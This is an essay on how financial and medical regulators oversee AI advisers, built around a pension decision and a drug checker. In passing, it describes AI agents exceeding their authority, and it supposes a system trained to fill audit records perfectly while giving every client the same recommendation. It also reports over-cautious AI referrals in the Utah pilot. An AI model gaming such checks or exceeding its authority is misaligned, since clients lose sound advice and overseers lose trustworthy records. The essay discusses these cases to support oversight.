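Experiments show that experts often follow a machine when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists assessed 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Even the very experienced radiologists would have done much better if they had ignored the wrong suggestions.

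Giving reviewers explanations does not reliably solve this. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. But in an experiment with 199 people published the same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that participants relied less on wrong advice when using versions of the system that made them think first, for instance by requiring their own decision before showing the recommendation. Participants also liked those versions least, so a firm that chose its software by staff satisfaction might pick a less effective version.

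Restrepo and colleagues warn about lawyers who relax too soon. Their paper includes no measurements of reviewers, but these experiments make the warning more plausible.

A reviewer needs time to check each recommendation. Someone who approves 120 pension recommendations in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, which is hardly enough to open the scheme's documents. The reviewer also needs to know enough about pensions to see what is missing, and must be free to disagree. If rejecting a recommendation requires a written justification and a call from her manager, while approving it takes one click, her signature partly reflects how much easier it is to approve.

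Firms can measure whether review works by slipping recommendations with known faults into the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. They can also check how many recommendations she rejects. If tests show that the system makes an unsound recommendation in 4% of cases, a good reviewer of 1,000 files should reject about 40, and one who rejects none is almost certainly not reviewing them.

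### A record for the pension question

Financial and medical regulators have their own record-keeping rules, but a useful record for an AI adviser can be quite short. The following invented record is for the 62-year-old woman whom the system advised to keep her pension.

| Item | Entry | How someone else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts obtained | Aged 62; no serious illness; no partner; £18,000 in savings; no debts; wants a secure income. Not asked: whether she wants to leave money to her children | Read the conversation |
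| Sources opened | Scheme statement and rules, all pages; current tax guidance | Compare the log with the saved copies |
| Alternatives compared | Keep £12,000 a year for life, rising with prices; take £250,000 and spend the same amount | Repeat the calculation |
| Uncertainty stated | Lump sum lasts until about 83, 89 or 95 if returns beat inflation by 0%, 2% or 3% a year; lifespan unknown | Find these figures in the answer she received |
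| Checks run | Separate calculator confirmed the ages; 20 reruns with a serious illness changed the recommendation in 16 | Run the tests again |
| Version used | Model, instructions and software versions, with date and time | Match them to the provider's release history |

The software should fill in as much of the record as possible from the log, because entries written by the model would only be a tidier version of its own account. The admission under "facts obtained" is valuable because it shows reviewers a gap they can judge. The omission could be careless if she had mentioned her children and the adviser had not followed it up, but it would be harmless if she had said that she had no heirs.

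The record takes away some of the client's privacy, since it puts her health, savings and family circumstances in one file. Amani and colleagues considered ordinary chatbot conversations sensitive enough to store on secured servers and delete within three years of finishing their study. A pension provider can't delete its records that soon if its advice may take twenty years to go wrong. It could store the client's name separately, restrict access and keep only the health details that affected the advice, but removing too much would prevent anyone from rerunning the case.

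The expense depends on the question. If reruns and storage added 50p to each answer, that would be trivial beside a decision about £250,000, but it would add £500,000 to the cost of a million drug questions. A drug checker needs a much smaller record, containing the patient's relevant facts, the entry it found, the edition of the reference and the version of the system. Auditing a random sample is cheaper than reviewing every answer. If an expert charges £60 an hour and takes ten minutes to check an answer, checking 2,000 of a million answers costs £20,000, or 2p for each answer given.

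Box-ticking is harder to prevent. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* points out that a checklist can verify what a system stated but not why. A provider could train its system to complete all six entries perfectly and still give every client the same recommendation. An auditor could expose this by picking records at random, changing an important fact in each and running the cases again. The auditor would need the model version named in each record, so a provider that replaces its model every few months would have to keep working copies of the old ones for as long as clients can bring claims.

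## What financial regulators require

A financial regulator can require a licensed firm to keep such a record and hand it over, even if no client has complained. The regulators discussed below mainly examine how a firm reached its recommendation, and none requires advisers to guarantee that an investment will do well. The UK also requires firms to find out how their customers fare. Most of the binding rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, and regulators' publications about AI are largely guidance on how to follow those rules.

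### The UK's Consumer Duty

Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty, a binding part of the FCA's rulebook, has required UK financial firms to "act to deliver good outcomes" for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives (Faegre Drinker, 2025). They must also offer products that meet customers' needs at a fair price, explain them clearly and provide adequate support.

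The FCA judges a firm under the Consumer Duty by comparing it with a prudent firm in the same business, even though a duty to deliver good outcomes, taken literally, would be a duty of result. The FCA accepts in its guidance that customers can lose money on investments whose risks they understood. A firm that recommends a sensible fund does not breach the Duty just because the market falls.

Besides following its procedures, the firm has to monitor what happens to customers and act if the results are poor, and its board must review those results at least once a year. A bank probably breaches the Duty if it finds that many customers misunderstand its AI assistant's explanation of fees and leaves the assistant unchanged, even if it built the assistant carefully. The Duty therefore covers both process and outcomes, but outcomes serve mainly as evidence of what the firm should have noticed and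 corrected.

The ban on causing foreseeable harm can be hard to apply to AI. *FCA Board Focuses on AI*, by Davis, Maclean and colleagues, reports that the FCA's board asked how one could "foresee harm" when a firm uses AI. A firm usually can't predict which customers will get a wrong answer, but it can often estimate from tests how many will.

Firms that give personal advice must also follow more specific suitability rules. They have to find out about the client's finances, knowledge and objectives, and take reasonable steps to make sure the recommendation suits the client. Clients can sue for losses caused by a breach of these rules, but not for a breach of the Consumer Duty alone. The Financial Ombudsman Service can still take a breach of the Duty into account and order compensation.

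Individual managers can be responsible too. Under the Senior Managers Regime, named people must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their part of the business, which is a test of process. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) reports the FCA's view that this responsibility remains even when a firm buys its AI from someone else. The FCA also treats the quality of a model's data as a matter of conduct, so managers can't dismiss bad data as a technical problem.

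### Why good outcomes become harder to prove

*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), the review for the FCA mentioned earlier, concluded that the UK framework was sound but would come under strain as AI acts more independently. The table adapts the review's analysis of how that strain grows.

| Human's role | What the AI does | Proving good outcomes under the Consumer Duty | Boundary of regulated advice |
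|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Established methods work | Clear |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts with the person | Established methods work | Clear |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | Still workable, with questions about fair value and suitability | Starts to blur |
| Approver | Prepares actions for the person to authorise | Consent and understanding are harder to show | Under pressure |
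| Observer | Acts within limits while the person monitors | Outcomes themselves may be hard to show | May no longer match how people make decisions |

A customer may agree once to let an AI make thousands of small decisions for her. She might not understand them, and could lose money before she notices anything wrong. The decisions are also tailored to her, so the firm has fewer similar customers to compare her with. An outside supplier may also change the model, which makes the cause of a bad result harder to trace.

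Suppose the woman of 62 takes her £250,000 and lets an AI agent invest it. The agent makes five trades a week, or 260 a year, at £4 each. Each trade might look reasonable, but together they cost her £1,040 a year, slightly more than a month of the pension she gave up. A reviewer who checked the trades one at a time could easily miss the total cost.

Mills recommends that firms keep testing systems after release, set up controls to detect unexpected behaviour, and show how they respond to problems. These proposals are sensible, but they would mostly produce evidence about the firm's controls. If outcomes become too hard to measure, the FCA may in practice have to judge firms more by their process, even though it says its approach focuses on outcomes.

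### The FCA's guidance of October and November 2026

Firms had struggled to work out how existing rules apply to AI, and a parliamentary committee had recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reproduced in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision of firms, its contact with the industry and its AI testing programmes (FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026)).

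The examples cover the Consumer Duty, vulnerable customers, governance, and firms' ability to cope with disruption. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) points out that they add no new requirements. One theme is that firms should test results across different groups of customers. Suppose an AI adviser makes unsuitable recommendations to 2% of 9,000 ordinary customers and 12% of 1,000 customers who are ill or recently bereaved. That is 300 unsuitable recommendations in 10,000, or 3% overall, but the rate is four times as high among the customers least able to cope with a mistake.

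Before the examples came out, some members of the industry group TheCityUK worried that such clarification might "harden into de facto prescriptive rules". That seems quite likely, because the FCA compares firms with a prudent firm, and published good practice is useful evidence of what a prudent firm does. A firm that departs from that practice hasn't automatically broken a rule, but it should expect to have to explain why. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA detected AI failings at more than 200 firms.

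In a speech on the day the examples appeared, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that firms' reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses. A near miss is a fault that harmed nobody, so regulators can learn from these reports about carelessness that never leads to a lawsuit.

On 24 November, the FCA published a further statement, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) describes it as guidance for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Firms should be able to show that they understand how independently an agent can act, what risks it creates, and which controls would work both in real time and under stress.

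Firms should also prepare for customers who use their own AI agents. A bank would need to know that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has agreed to and what the agent may do. The FCA wants firms to consider whether to accept any payments that an agent orders. O'Hanlon (2026) reported the FCA's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*.

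These are mostly questions about process, and the FCA can check a bank's answers without waiting to find out whether the customer benefited.

### The United States

American brokers and investment advisers have different legal duties. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates both, though states supervise many smaller advisers.

Brokers who make recommendations to retail customers have had to comply with the SEC's Regulation Best Interest since June 2020. Under its care obligation, a broker must use reasonable diligence, care and skill to understand a recommendation's risks, rewards and costs, and must have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in the particular customer's best interest. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said it would assess compliance based on the circumstances at the time of the recommendation, not in hindsight, so the duty concerns the broker's process.

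The care obligation also requires a broker who recommends a series of transactions to have a reasonable basis for believing that they are not excessive when taken together, even if each looks sensible alone.

Investment advisers, including automated ones, have a binding fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. According to the SEC's 2019 interpretation, they must learn enough about a client's objectives, reasonably investigate investments and avoid putting their own interests ahead of the client's. Like the prudent investor rule for trustees, this duty does not make an adviser liable just because an investment loses money.

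In 2023 Betterment, an automated investment adviser, paid $9 million to settle SEC charges over a service meant to reduce clients' taxes. The SEC found that Betterment had not told clients about a change in how often its software scanned their accounts, and that coding errors had stopped the service from working for some of them. Clients lost about $4 million in possible tax benefits. The SEC objected to the difference between what Betterment had told clients about its process and what the software did, not to how the investments performed.

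In 2022 three Schwab companies paid $187 million over automated portfolios that held a lot of cash. Schwab had presented the cash as part of a disciplined investment method. According to the SEC, Schwab's data showed that the cash would leave clients with less money under most market conditions, while Schwab profited by lending it out. Even if the software followed its instructions perfectly, it could have served the company better than the client.

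In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on such conflicts in the use of predictive analytics, including AI. If a firm's technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effects, and disclosing it would not have been enough. Firms might have needed tests like the one described earlier, in which a tester changes only whether the company profits from a recommendation. Critics complained that the proposal was so broad it could cover ordinary spreadsheets.

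The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 and said it would issue a new one if it later decided to act on the subject. The withdrawal left the existing duties of brokers and advisers in place, but firms avoided a specific obligation to look for conflicts of interest in their AI systems and remove their effects.

FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has binding rules on supervision, communications and records. In a June 2024 notice, it reminded brokers that these rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, and it added no new ones. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA discussed AI agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority or take so many steps that a firm can't trace how they reached a result. It suggested that firms track agents' actions, restrict what they can do and decide where a person should step in. The report is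 guidance about process, but a broker that ignored it might have trouble showing that its supervision was reasonable.

### The European Union, Singapore and Australia

Regulators in these places also rely mainly on general duties that firms owed before they started to use AI.

| Place | Binding duty | Guidance on AI or digital advice | What the duty tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess whether an investment suits the client | ESMA's public statement of May 2024 | What the firm learned about the client and whether the recommendation fits |
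| Singapore | Have a reasonable basis for a recommendation | Draft guidelines on AI risk, published in November 2025 | The investigation and reasoning behind the recommendation |
| Australia | Act in the client's best interests and give appropriate advice | ASIC's 2016 guide to digital advice | The steps the adviser took and the content of the advice |

Under European rules, using an automated system to give investment advice does not reduce a firm's responsibility for assessing suitability. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, applied the general rules to AI in a 2024 statement, which is not itself binding. It recommended testing, human oversight and records of how firms use AI. ESMA was also concerned about staff who use public tools such as ChatGPT without their managers' knowledge, which leaves the firm unable to test those tools or record their use.

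The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI guidelines for all financial institutions, including financial advisers. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Riskier uses would need stronger controls. The consultation ended on 31 January 2026, and firms would have twelve months to adapt after the final version appeared, so the transition would end in February 2027 at the earliest. Such guidelines are not law in Singapore, but failing to follow them can affect how the authority rates a firm's risk.

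Australia has directly debated whether to judge financial advisers on process or outcomes. Under a safe harbour in its Corporations Act, advisers meet their duty to act in the client's best interests if they can prove they took certain steps, such as identifying the client's needs, filling gaps in the information and investigating suitable products. The advice must also be appropriate for the client, so completing the steps doesn't excuse advice that plainly doesn't fit. When a computer program gives the advice, the company offering it owes these duties.

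Michelle Levy, a lawyer who reviewed Australian financial advice for the government in 2022, thought the law put too much emphasis on procedure. She proposed a duty to give "good advice", judged by its content. The advice would have to suit the client's purpose on the information available when the adviser gave it, but the adviser would not have to guarantee returns. By December 2024 the government had announced that it would remove the safe harbour steps but keep a duty to act in the client's best interests.

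Levy's distinction is useful for AI because steps that take a human adviser hours are much weaker evidence of care when software completes them in seconds. An expert's view of the advice itself therefore matters more.

ASIC, the Australian regulator, expects firms that offer digital advice to have people who understand the algorithms, and to test and review the advice regularly. In 2024 it examined AI use at 23 financial firms and found that nearly half had no policies covering consumer fairness or bias.

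### Where regulated advice begins

These duties apply only to people and companies that carry on regulated activities. In the UK, regulated advice generally means a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. "You should give up your pension" can be regulated advice, while an explanation of how pensions work usually isn't. Firms need FCA permission to give regulated advice as a business.

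UK firms can also apply for permission to offer what the FCA calls targeted support, which lets them make the same recommendation to a group of customers with similar characteristics. A firm might suggest one course to everyone of a certain age with too little in savings. A general-purpose chatbot can base its answer on one person's health, debts and plans. The regulated firm may therefore have to give a less personal answer than the chatbot, and firms complained to Mills about this.

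The FCA says it does not regulate general-purpose chatbots and that their users are not receiving regulated advice. In her October speech, Rusu said the FCA's answer was to make the existing boundary clear, "not simply to expand our remit" (Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026)). She asked AI providers to add clear and consistent disclaimers when their systems give financial information or advice, but set no deadline. Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not push for new legislation (Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026)).

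The November statement narrows the exception somewhat. A company can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament has set the boundary according to what businesses do. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, puts that boundary where an agent starts to act, for instance by moving money or arranging a loan. That is the clearest case, but Albu includes financial advice among the activities that may need authorisation, so an agent that only gives advice might need it too.

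Gareth Fatchett, a solicitor, disagrees with where the FCA has drawn the regulatory line. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026) accepts the real legal complications but argues that the FCA's conclusion about chatbots "deserves serious scrutiny". To test that conclusion, his firm asked several widely available AI models for financial advice.

The objection has some force because, if the law depends on the activity, it is odd that a tailored recommendation is regulated when it comes from a pension company's assistant but not when a general chatbot gives the same one. The consumer group Which? has found that chatbots give inaccurate financial advice, and a peer cited its findings in a question to the government in November 2025. The Treasury minister Lord Livermore replied that many people lack support with financial decisions and are increasingly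 turning to general-purpose models (Parallel Parliament, *Financial Services*, 2025).

That lack of support is also the best argument for the FCA's caution. If every chatbot had to meet an adviser's duties, providers might block personal questions about money, much as Ramakrishnan fears they would block health questions under strict liability. There is also a legal difficulty, because authorisation depends partly on whether a company carries on the regulated activity "by way of business", and it isn't obvious how that test applies to a tool that answers questions about almost everything.

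Disclaimers are a weak substitute for a duty of care. They could correct some misunderstandings. In an FCA survey of current and prospective investors, 44% of the younger people wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. But a disclaimer doesn't improve a bad recommendation, and users may stop noticing one that appears under every answer.

Mills recommended that the FCA review this boundary within three to six months, which would mean between October 2026 and January 2027. The Designated Activities Regime is one option short of full authorisation. It lets the Treasury bring a particular activity within the FCA's rules. Those rules could, for example, require a chatbot to ask about health before it recommends giving up a guaranteed pension, which would address the most serious omission in the running example.

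American law also distinguishes between personal and impersonal investment advice. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that publishers of impersonal investment newsletters did not have to register as investment advisers. A chatbot that tailors its answer to one person's savings fits that exception less clearly.

### The pension question at a licensed firm

UK law gives the 62-year-old woman more protection than most people who ask about money. Because her guaranteed pension is worth more than £30,000, the scheme must check that she has received advice from an authorised adviser before she gives it up. A qualified pension transfer specialist has to give or check that advice, so a firm can't send her an AI system's answer unchecked. Under FCA guidance, the adviser should start by assuming that giving up the guarantee would be unsuitable.

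Suppose the firm's AI system asks about her health, other income and plans, the specialist checks its reasoning, and the firm advises her to keep the pension. The firm has probably met its duties even if she dies at 66, as in the earlier example.

Suppose the system never asks about her health, the specialist doesn't notice, and they advise her to take the money. The firm has probably broken the suitability rules even if markets boom and she ends up rich. She would have no loss to claim for, but the FCA could still act against the firm.

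After thousands of steelworkers left the British Steel Pension Scheme, the FCA estimated that 46% of the advice they had received was unsuitable, and it set up a compensation scheme. By then interest rates had risen, which made it cheaper to replace the pensions they had lost, so some of the workers who had received unsuitable advice were owed nothing. The FCA judged the advice by its suitability and used outcomes to work out the compensation.

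The Consumer Duty would also require the firm to look beyond her case. If the firm found that its system often failed to ask about health, it would have to fix the fault and consider whether other clients had lost money.

### The pension question put to a chatbot

If she asks a general-purpose chatbot at home, the FCA's suitability rules and the Consumer Duty do not apply to its answer, and she can't complain about it to the Financial Ombudsman Service. She might have a claim in negligence or consumer law, subject to the difficulties described earlier.

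If the chatbot told her to take the £250,000, the law would still require her to see an authorised adviser before giving up the pension. The adviser might discover what the chatbot had failed to ask. But she might arrive with her mind made up, and she would not have to follow the adviser's recommendation.

She has no such protection if the chatbot tells her to keep the pension. Suppose she is seriously ill and would be better off with the money, but the chatbot doesn't ask about her health. She does nothing, so the scheme has no reason to check whether she took advice, and no adviser sees her case. In the earlier example, 50 of the thousand women were in this position. People with ordinary pension savings and no valuable guarantee are more exposed, because they can usually withdraw the money without taking regulated advice.

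The provider would probably need FCA authorisation if it sold a pension service that made personal recommendations, or if it let the chatbot arrange the transfer and invest the £250,000. It would then owe her the duties of an authorised firm, even if the underlying model and its answer to her first question stayed the same.

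## What medical regulators require

The FCA can examine a financial firm's advice, managers and records together, but in medicine different bodies do these jobs. Device regulators check whether a product performs as its maker claims and whether the maker builds it properly. Professional bodies, such as the state boards that license American doctors, examine how a clinician acted. Other laws govern particular decisions, such as an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. If an AI adviser gives a wrong answer about two drugs, its maker, the pharmacist and the hospital may each face a different question about it.

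### When the FDA treats software as a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include software that a company intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians decide. The agency explains how it reads that exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it reissued on 29 January. The guidance does not bind anyone, but it interprets four conditions that come from the statute. Software escapes device regulation under this exclusion only if it meets all of them:

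- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

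To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that companies explain in plain language how they developed and tested the software, and whether the patients in their data resemble the clinician's own. It also recommends that the software point out missing information about the patient. In one of the agency's examples, a program ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. The clinician knows what patient information the program used, but she can't open the full studies or see which ones best match her patient. The FDA would therefore regulate the program as a device.

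The clinician also needs time for the review. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble may avoid regulation, but one that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours is regulated. The FDA's reason is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which grows when they have to act urgently.

Under the January update, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements just because software offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists this among the three main changes since 2022. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the new guidance lets companies sell more products without prior FDA review.

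The exclusion relies on a clinician's check instead of official testing. The clinician must be able to review the recommendation, but nobody has to show that she does. In the mammography experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. Showing only one recommendation may make this worse, because the clinician has no alternative on the screen to compare it with.

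### What makers of AI devices have to show

If software counts as a medical device, the evidence its maker needs depends on the risk. Many AI devices reach the US market after the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. The riskiest devices need full approval, which requires evidence that they are safe and effective. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices test them on data kept separate from the training data and report results for different groups of patients.

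Two common measures are sensitivity, the share of real problems a device detects, and specificity, the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 prescriptions through a drug checker, and 100 of them contain a dangerous combination. If sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the checker catches 95 of the dangerous prescriptions and misses five. It also gives false warnings about 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so about five warnings in six are false. A pharmacist who notices this may start to dismiss warnings without reading them, including the true ones. A checker with the same test results could therefore make patients much safer in one hospital than in another.

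Device makers must also investigate complaints, correct faults, and document how they design and test their products. The FDA can act against a company for poor records or testing before anyone proves that its product has injured a patient.

AI systems change often, and a significant change to a device normally needs a new submission to the FDA. Since 2022, US law has let makers instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes what they intend to change, how they will test each change and what risks it could create. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those changes without asking again. The plan for a drug checker might allow retraining every three months, provided that each new version still catches 95% of the dangerous combinations in a test set that the developers cannot see. It would not allow the company to start selling the checker to patients, because that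 is a new use.

After release, makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, as well as some malfunctions, usually within 30 days. This works only if someone suspects the device. If a patient with failing kidneys gets worse after the device misses a drug interaction, his doctors may blame the disease, and the maker may never hear of the case.

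### The United Kingdom and the European Union

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose under rules from 2002. Makers can place some of it in the lowest risk class and certify it themselves. The MHRA has proposed moving more software into higher classes, where an outside body must assess it. In September 2025 it also set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend a new framework. The commission asked for evidence on how to keep patients safe as systems change and how to divide responsibility between companies, health organisations and clinicians. Stricter monitoring rules took effect in June 2025, giving makers more detailed duties to collect data on devices in use and report serious incidents.

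The EU regulates more decision-support software than the United States does. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved. In 2017, under the previous rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a program was a medical device if it used a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. The same drug checker could therefore be regulated as a medical device in Germany but not in the United States. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the classification of some software.

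The AI Act classes AI devices that need a notified body as "high-risk" and will add duties for them, including logging, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency and pricing health insurance. The existing device rules apply in the meantime, and the delay does not affect the new Product Liability Directive.

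### What professional bodies expect of doctors

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline doctors in the United States. In April 2024 it adopted the position that doctors who use AI in clinical practice remain responsible for the patient's care and accountable for harm. They should understand the tool's limits and be able to give a sound reason for following or rejecting its recommendation. A doctor who follows the recommendation and can't explain why may fall short of the standard of care.

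This duty concerns process, so following a recommendation that turns out to be wrong does not in itself breach it. A board can also discipline a doctor before any patient is injured, so it could act against one who approves AI-written prescriptions without reading them, even if every prescription is correct. But in practice boards depend heavily on complaints, and unharmed patients rarely complain.

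The FSMB's position does not bind the boards, which apply their own states' laws. Some legislatures have since made similar requirements law. Texas, for example, now requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and tell patients about its use. Utah, by contrast, has suspended some of its licensing rules for trials of AI that prescribes medication.

### Blame for following and blame for ignoring

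Doctors worry that they could be liable whether or not they use AI advice. *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) calls this dual liability exposure, because a doctor may be liable for relying on a wrong recommendation and also for not using an accurate tool that was available.

Suppose a patient takes a blood thinner to prevent strokes, and his doctor wants to prescribe a second drug. An AI system warns that the two drugs are dangerous together and recommends stopping the blood thinner. If the warning is wrong and the doctor follows the advice, the patient may have a stroke that the blood thinner would have prevented. If the warning is right and she ignores it, he may bleed badly.

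She does not automatically lose in either case, because under tests such as *Bolam* an error is not enough to prove negligence. If she opens the source behind the warning, finds that it concerns a dose ten times higher than her patient's, and writes this down before continuing both drugs, she has a good defence even if he bleeds. A doctor who made the same choice but dismissed the warning unread has a much weaker one. Doctors are therefore at legal risk mainly when they can't give a reason for their decision, which is also what concerns the FSMB.

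Still, the two risks may not be equal. Mock jurors were harsher on doctors who rejected an AI's standard advice than on those who accepted it. Wei and colleagues add that patients may sue the doctor because a claim against the software's maker is harder to prove. They cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016. The new directive is meant to make such claims easier.

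They also note that France, Italy and many US states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. Suppose a doctor ignores a correct warning and the patient suffers a €100,000 injury. Heeding the warning would have raised his chance of avoiding it from 40% to 70%. A court that values the lost chance directly could award him 30% of his loss, or €30,000, even if he can't show that heeding the warning would probably have prevented the injury. This makes ignoring good advice riskier, but a doctor who follows bad advice can also reduce a patient's chances.

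Aiersilan proposes that hospitals formally protect clinicians who critically override a flawed AI recommendation. That could reduce the pressure to agree with the AI, but a doctor often can't know whether a recommendation is flawed until later. The protection should depend on her reasons at the time, because covering only overrides that turned out to be right would leave a careful doctor who was wrong unprotected.

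Aiersilan would also treat the doctor and the AI together as a single entity responsible for a diagnosis. This describes shared work quite well, but the pair has no licence that a regulator could revoke and no money to compensate a patient. A court would still have to divide the damages between the doctor, the hospital and the AI provider.

### Laws about particular decisions

Several American laws regulate how health organisations use AI, whether or not the software counts as a medical device.

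| Law | Applies since | Who has to comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rule 45 CFR 92.210 | May 2025 for the duties described here | Health organisations that receive federal funds | Make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination from decision tools |
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Health plans and insurers | Leave decisions that care is not medically necessary to a qualified clinician |
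| California AB 3030 | January 2025 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | Label AI-written clinical messages to patients, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them |
| Texas SB 1188 | September 2025 | Health practitioners | Review AI-generated records and disclose the use of AI in diagnosis |
| California AB 489 | January 2026 | Companies that develop or deploy AI | Do not suggest that an AI system holds a healthcare licence |

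The federal rule covers most hospitals, many doctors and many insurers. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation as they applied to gender identity, but left the other protections in place.

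A drug tool can create this risk through its formula for kidney function, which affects the safe dose of many medicines. One older formula multiplied the result by about 1.16 if the patient was Black. If two patients of the same age and sex have identical blood tests, and the formula gives 52 for the patient who is not Black, it gives just over 60 for the Black patient. A tool that recommends a lower dose for results below 60 would then recommend it only for the first patient, and the Black patient may get too much of the drug.

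American kidney specialists recommended a formula that does not use race in 2021. A hospital that has never asked which formula its tool uses would struggle to show that it had made reasonable efforts. A large hospital that asked, tested the tool on its own patients and replaced the formula would probably meet the duty, even if some other bias remained undetected. When it issued the rule, the health department said it would consider an organisation's size and resources, and whether the developer had told it about possible discrimination. The rule also bans discrimination itself, so reasonable efforts might not protect the hospital from every claim.

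Under California's SB 1120, an insurer may use AI to sort requests for treatment, but only a licensed doctor or another competent clinician may refuse one as medically unnecessary. The AI must also use the patient's own history, not only data about groups.

The clinician's involvement can become a formality. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case in a computerised system for refusing claims. Cigna disputed the reporting. The California law lets state officials inspect insurers' AI tools, which should help them find out whether clinicians really make the decisions.

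### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing how much of this human review doctors can safely give up. A 2024 state law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular rules for a company while the company tests an AI product. In October 2025 the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year.

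Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows an AI system to renew a patient's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on an approved list of about 190. The system may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances. Patients must prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or label. The system then looks for a more recent prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and changes in health, and checks for interactions with the patient's other medicines. It must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any time.

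Human review decreases in three phases:

1. A doctor reviews every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to a pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. Doctors then review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Fortune (2026) reports that the company describes a stricter first phase, with 250 reviews for each category of medication. Spread over all 190 drugs, 250 patients is little more than one per drug. The list includes blood thinners and flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous rhythms, so good results for common allergy tablets would not show that the system handles these riskier drugs safely.

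The number of renewals reviewed also limits what doctors can conclude about rare errors. If they found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If they found none among 1,250, that upper limit would fall to about 0.24%.

Doctronic must send the state monthly reports with approval rates, agreement rates, complaints and a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm it learns of, and it promises in its proposal to log every decision point. But the agreement exempts the system from a telehealth rule about giving patients their medical records. It may therefore be easier for the state than for an injured patient to find out how the system reached its decision.

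### What the trial has found

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information about a case, a second doctor reviewed it. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor thought the renewal was appropriate. The doctors thought 31% of the system's referrals for clinical reasons were overly cautious.

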